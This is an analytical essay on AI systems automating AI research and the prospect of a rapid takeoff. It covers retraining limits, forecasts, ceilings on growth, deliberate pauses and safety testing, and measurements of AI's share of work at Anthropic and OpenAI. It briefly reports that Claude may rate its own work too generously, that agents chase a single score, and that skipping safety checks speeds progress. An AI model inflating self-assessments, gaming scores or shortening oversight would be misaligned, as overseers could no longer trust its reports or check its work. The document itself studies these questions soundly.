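Learning may be another slow part. An AI system can reason much faster than a person, but today's language models acquire many of their deepest skills in training. If research requires a long series of new skills, each building on the last, automated researchers might have to wait for the next model before taking the next step. Notes and longer memories reduce this problem. A method that let models learn such skills while they work could remove it, and might suddenly shorten generation time.

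### Having to train each model from scratch

Training time seems to be the most obvious limit on how quickly the rounds could follow one another, though better algorithms can also shorten it. Tom Davidson examined this effect in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note.

Davidson first estimated how many times software efficiency has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. His median estimate was about five, which corresponds to an r of 1.25 in the earlier equation if λ is 1. To double the pace of the whole loop, a laboratory also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computing power, rather than a smarter model with the same amount. Training then takes half as long on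 the same chips.

With retraining, the pace of the whole loop therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. Acceleration takes about 20 percent longer but doesn't stop. This is equivalent to r falling from 1.25 to 1.2. Retraining slows a very explosive process by a larger proportion. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have doubled the pace, it would now take two.

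Davidson's second approach was a spreadsheet model. It starts when an AI system that took 100 days to train has just automated all AI research, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms, and the other half to continually retraining the AI. The next table gives the number of months until the calculated capability becomes infinite.

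| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining needed | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Retraining, first run lasted 30 days | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |
| Retraining, first run lasted 100 days | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |

The cases further to the right also start with shorter doubling times, so they are more extreme in two ways. With a 100-day initial run, retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long, far more than the 20 percent increase in the first calculation. That calculation assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. The spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take more than three months. So retraining would be less of an obstacle if automation arrived gradually.

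Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter, or AI could gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining. These include better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a finished model.

The spreadsheet underestimates speed by leaving out these improvements, but it also adds the effects of new algorithms to the model continuously, with no minimum length for a round. A laboratory that had to finish and test each model before using it would be slower. If finishing and testing always took at least some minimum time, Ord's theorem implies that the laboratory's progress could never reach infinity. The first calculation also depends on training splitting well across many chips. Davidson warned that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it doesn't.

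### Large speed-ups from weaker feedback

A laboratory could make dangerously fast progress even if its rounds of improvement never got shorter. Ord points out that if AI permanently made research ten times as fast, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, even though the shape of the progress curve would not have changed.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the gain from full automation when the feedback stays below the threshold, a case the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had raised. It assumes computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and combines two effects. First, the research workforce grows faster, because its size now depends on the supply of chips and its quality rises with larger training runs. Second, the feedback from better software then multiplies the growth rate by a factor like the 1/(1 − r) in the earlier calculation with growing chip supplies.

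To see how the effects combine, suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally and grow at the same rate before automation. If automation makes labour grow twice as fast, total research effort grows 1.5 times as fast. Feedback with a strength of 0.5 doubles that, so software progress becomes three times as fast. Davidson's quick best guess was similar, at 3.3 times. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing computing power for the rest, AI progress as a whole becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

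These are long-run rates, so they don't include the initial burst from gaining a huge number of researchers at once. But they depend on a growing supply of chips. If growth in computing power halved in the example, software progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before automation. A company that automated its research just as it ran out of money for chips might therefore see a smaller speed-up than it expected.

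### How much progress in how little time?

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in under a year depends mainly on the speed of research just after full automation, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of better software. The following calculation shows the effect of the first two, assuming that efficiency used to double every nine months, λ is 1, and the number of chips stays fixed.

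| Initial speed-up | r | Months for 3 years' worth of progress | Months for 10 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.8 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 times | 0.8 | 4.8 | 43 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The initial speed matters most for a short burst of progress. With a tenfold speed-up, three years of progress takes less than five months whether r is above or below the threshold of 1. For ten years of progress, r matters much more. In the third case, three years of progress still takes less than five months, but ten years of progress takes more than three and a half years.

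At the old pace, three years of progress is a 16-fold gain in efficiency, and ten years is roughly a 10,000-fold gain. If software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a limit, none of the four cases would achieve ten years' worth of progress. The distance to the limit is the most speculative of the three inputs, since it depends partly on guesses about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and nobody has built anything close enough to check those guesses.

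A generation time of three months would also change the table, though it would barely affect the first case. The last case requires 13 doublings in six and a half months, which could happen only if most of the gains came without training a new model, or if each new model were many times as efficient as the one before.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a longer stretch of development, which it divides into stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace all the programmers at a company building advanced AI. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, which means skill in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research.

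Faster coding helps less and less in this model, because experiments still need chips. The fastest takeoffs come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. They usually require each doubling of capability to take less time than the last, so taste has to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In some runs of the model, AI goes from fully automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

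Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave probabilities for how long it would take to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. His definition of superintelligence is demanding. The AI must outperform the best people at virtually all mental work, by twice the margin by which they outperform the median professional.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's overall judgement |
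|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| Less than 3 years | 43 percent | 60 percent |

He raised the model's figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These feedback loops are slow, so they have more effect over three years than over one, which is why his second adjustment is much larger. He also thought that laboratories with abundant AI labour would shift towards research that needs fewer experiments.

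Lifland's 30 percent is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent. His period starts earlier, before AI has good research taste, and has to end with superintelligence. Their estimate is for three years' worth of progress after full automation, which might fall well short of superintelligence.

In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast of when the first stage would end, partly because of a new version of METR's time horizon measurements. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An earlier start doesn't imply a shorter takeoff. Kokotajlo had written in December that he didn't much trust the forecasting model on dates, and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

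The complexity of the AI Futures Model is one reason to treat its forecasts with caution. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, against eight in METR's own model. One of the 33 governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. According to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Such a flexible model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but its probabilities reflect its makers' judgement at least as much as data.

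### Where growth would level off

Every forecast of a takeoff's length needs an end point. Ord distinguishes several ceilings, and the highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, couldn't predict some chaotic systems and would lose some unfair games. Matter and energy set a lower ceiling. Particular technologies may have lower ceilings still, with the best possible silicon chip falling far short of what physics allows and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm.

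A shortage of training data could stop progress in particular skills at an even lower level. A self-improving system might also get stuck because of a flaw in the AI it started from, or because its own software had become too complicated for it to improve. So a takeoff would not necessarily end with a perfect reasoner, and two takeoffs could end at very different levels.

The standard equation for growth that meets a ceiling is:

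dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on capability. At a tenth of K, capability grows at 90 percent of the rate it would have without a ceiling. At half of K, it grows at half that rate, and at K it stops growing. The early part of the curve is therefore almost no help in predicting where growth will end.

Ord combines a ceiling with a shortest round and finds it plausible that a takeoff would go through these phases:

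1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months in the first phase and every month in the third. The third phase could then last at most about ten months before growth slowed if it started a thousandfold below the ceiling, or about 20 months if it started a millionfold below. A hyperbola might fit the second phase very well but fail completely in the third.

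This makes it hard to use measurements taken during a takeoff to predict how far it will go. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion. A strong loop today is evidence for an explosion and a weak one is evidence against it, but he would also want to know how the loop's strength has been changing and how far the generation time could fall.

Some measures of capability can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system fails once in every 10 tasks, then once in 20, then once in 40, the number of tasks between failures grows exponentially while its success rate rises only from 90 to 97.5 percent. If it stopped making mistakes, the first measure would be infinite and the second would be 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the first measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds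 of task METR uses, but the system could still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with new ideas.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. His mathematics doesn't establish this by itself. It rules out infinite growth in a finite time when the rounds have a minimum length, but most people would still call exponential growth with a one-month doubling time an explosion.

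### Delay by choice

A company or a government can also lengthen the rounds deliberately. Ord lists some ways to do this, including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses when AI reaches particular levels.

A delay lowers the long-run growth rate only if it recurs. If a laboratory doubles efficiency in every 13-week round, efficiency grows 16-fold a year. A single two-week pause makes everything afterwards arrive two weeks late, but growth then continues at the same rate. Adding two weeks of safety testing to every round reduces growth to about 11-fold a year.

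A check that takes a fixed time slows a fast takeoff far more than a slow one. If a round took only one week, the same two weeks of testing would stretch it to three, and the laboratory would get about 17 doublings a year instead of 52. Testing could itself set the minimum generation time, as long as nobody shortened or skipped it.

The effect of a pause also depends on what stops. If a laboratory halts only its main training run, its researchers can keep testing algorithms, and the next run can recover some of the lost progress. The laboratory would recover much less if it also stopped using its AI researchers.

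Faster progress also makes it more tempting to skip the delay. A two-week pause leaves a laboratory about 4 percent behind a rival that keeps going if efficiency doubles every nine months, but behind by a factor of four if it doubles every week. A rule that applied to all the leading laboratories would avoid this problem, but someone would have to know how long their rounds were. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

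## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

Ord's proposal would have laboratories report how long their rounds take. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish other figures about AI's part in their research, such as how much of the work it does and how much faster their staff think it makes them. None of these directly measures how much faster AI is improving. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI.

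### Who writes the code?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. These figures exclude scripts and experimental code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when those are included.

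Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents may write more lines than a job needs, and some of the code does things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. A line count also leaves out the work of deciding what the code should do.

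Code can pass every test and still be bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. METR found that maintainers of those projects would reject roughly half of the passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote. Merged code at Anthropic has also passed review, but Claude now does some of the reviewing. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although others disagree.

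### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers coding and the rest of the company's AI research and development. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

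IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into broader and narrower groups, with 378 in the narrowest tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude chose the level of AI involvement.

Claude may rate its own work too generously. Even if its ratings are accurate, the index could make the change look more sudden than it was, because it counts how many tasks have passed a threshold. Suppose AI did 75 percent of every task in February and 85 percent in August, and a task counts as "led" from 80 percent. The index would jump from zero to 100 percent, while the share left to people would fall only from 25 to 15 percent.

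The list of tasks may also be a problem, because it comes from a month when Claude was already in use throughout the company. It probably includes work that is done only because AI made it easy. AI is likely to lead a lot of that work, and losing that work might barely delay the next model.

### How many hours do the agents work?

Agents at Anthropic began working more total hours than its employees in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Before June, people there had worked more hours than agents.

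By a simple count of hours, the crossover has already happened at both companies, but Bostrom weighted effort by its quality and these counts don't. A Russian article on Anthropic's study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), notes that the hours cover time spent computing and using tools, which may not have produced anything useful. Nobody has published a figure for what an agent's hour is worth. If an agent's hour at OpenAI is worth a third of a researcher's, agents supply about half of the research labour, and if it is worth a twentieth, they supply about 13 percent.

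Spending on agents has risen just as steeply. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. According to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's chart, the median stayed near zero in February, hovered around $150 in June and early July, and then roughly quadrupled by late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

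These figures are consistent with OpenAI's earlier report of a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference. But they measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, which a company can double by running twice as many agents, whether or not the extra agents find anything.

### How well does AI do research tasks?

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

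The size of these gains depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so Claude could not make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. Comparisons between models are fairer, because they all start from the same code. But unlike most research, this job is nearly ideal for an agent, because it has a fixed goal and a result the agent can measure within minutes.

In a less tidy example from AI safety, Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

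The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Lambert's complaint that agents are good at improving a single score seems to apply here, since the result was less useful than its nearly perfect score suggested.

Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It found 129 moments in real working sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

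These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, and the 20 percent applied to Mythos Preview, its proposal would win about 42 percent of the time. The real mix is unknown, and a judge with hindsight may favour a step that merely turned out well. I therefore trust the rise from 51 to 64 percent more than either number alone.

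OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

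OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to writing up the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a bad project takes only a sentence, while building the project might take thousands of lines of code.

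### How much faster do people think they work?

In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' mistake still matters because most later productivity figures rely on people's own estimates.

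The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration is one of these. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people had answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In a May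 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had been putting this kind of work off and is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on it. The fixes may therefore have been worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

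### Are the models improving faster?

METR tried to measure the result instead of the effort. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for models the company had not released. METR compared how many points a year the models had gained since October 2025 with the earlier rate. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also looked at data on computing power and staff numbers, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

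There are now several estimates of the change in pace. The September figure comes from the system card (the technical document Anthropic publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure of 1.7 comes from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
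| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last two rows, which Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, are a good reason not to take the doubling too literally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the companies' scores hard to compare.

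The 1.9 also depends on the choice of baseline. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a quarter higher than the baseline, 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes its own index has risen faster since early 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so progress in that period was probably not slow compared with the years before.

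Much of the case depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz writes that, based only on the released models, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend given the internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

Some people had already doubted that the jump in progress at Mythos Preview would last. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model was larger than its predecessors, in which case progress might slow again once growth in computing power returned to its trend. The essay also mentions, without having checked it, an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who used Claude to convert the model's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result. METR has since looked at Anthropic's compute data and is confident that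 faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the models. It also doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

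METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project.

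The evidence that Anthropic's models are now improving faster seems fairly good to me, but it is poor evidence that they are improving exactly twice as fast. The index also covers only well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check.

### Why such a large share gives such a small speed-up

Simple arithmetic helps explain why progress has only about doubled, even though AI takes part in over 90 percent of the work and makes people feel 12 times as productive.

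Suppose a job used to take 100 hours of human work, and AI now leads 26 hours' worth of it, with supervision taking a tenth of the old time. AI collaborates on another 65 hours' worth and halves the time people need. The last 9 hours are unchanged. The job now takes people about 44 hours, so they finish it 2.3 times as fast, even though AI takes part in 91 percent of it. They spend nearly three-quarters of the remaining time on the collaborative work, where they still direct AI closely.

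Labour is also only one input to research. If it has a weight of a third and no chips are added, making labour 2.3 times as productive raises total research effort only 1.3-fold. The next table applies the same weight to the staff estimates. Its figures for the overall pace of AI progress are based on the assumptions that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, and that algorithms account for half of all AI progress and steadily growing compute for the rest.

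| Productivity gain that staff report | 4 times | 6 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research effort | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

Even a 12-fold gain would make AI progress only 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's guess. I wouldn't read much into the match, because the staff estimates are probably too high and the weight on labour might be too low, and these errors could cancel out. But the table shows that a very large gain for individuals is compatible with a modest one for the company.

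People have also become a bottleneck in the work they do with agents. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to reply. Setting up and supervising AI took 22 percent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 percent the previous autumn. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could fill more than half the working week. Anthropic says reviewing code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

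Faster models do little to shorten a queue of results waiting for people to review them. A company could shorten the queue by letting AI check more of its own work, at the risk of missing mistakes. This would speed up research without a new model. The queue might also explain some of the gap between what agents can do in tests and what laboratories get from them.

### Telling feedback from growing inputs

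Larger staffs and more computing power may explain part of the faster pace. Anthropic kept enlarging its technical teams while it adopted agents, and OpenAI notes that its record number of experiments per researcher in August came after a large increase in computing power. Even an acceleration caused entirely by AI may not be self-sustaining, because feedback too weak to sustain acceleration on its own also speeds up progress while the supply of chips grows.

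Burtsev proposes measuring the parts of the loop separately. His main quantity, the recursive reproduction number, is:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / hardening

The potential gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The share that gets through is the fraction of this gain that remains after review, testing and integration into the next system. Hardening is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. The threshold for gains to build on one another is 1.

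Suppose one more point of capability could make research 20 percent more productive, but only half of that gain gets through, and each point makes the next one 15 percent harder. The reproduction number is then about 0.67. If the company fixes its review process so that 90 percent of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the model is the same and people are still involved in the work.

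Some of these quantities are much better measured than others in published work. Tests like the one with training code give some idea of the potential gain. The waiting agents and unread results suggest that much of that gain is lost, though nobody has estimated what percentage. There is even less public evidence on hardening inside the laboratories. Measuring it would require tracking how much effort each further gain in efficiency takes, which is difficult while the amount of AI labour changes every month.

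In Burtsev's model, growth also depends on the length of a development cycle. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much money and computing power the company adds. Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months, but its cycle could still be longer than a month or so, because the models' training may have overlapped and training is only part of a cycle.

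Figures from one company could leave out feedback between companies. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared tools and former employees, the combined number is 1.1. Gains would grow across the field even though neither laboratory could sustain them alone.

Burtsev also points to proposals for tracking how widely researchers use AI, how they spend their time, and how AI's help affects later progress. The last is the most informative. A laboratory could measure it by giving some teams last year's model and others the newest one, with the same chips and comparable projects, and seeing which teams found better algorithms. The teams with the older model would work more slowly for a few months, and few researchers would volunteer for that.

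Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that the laboratories could release more easily: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how their research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produced. With these figures, outsiders could redo the calibration without relying on staff polls. Two of the economists acknowledge in a METR note that the laboratories released a lot of useful data over the previous six months, but say the laboratories could release much more.
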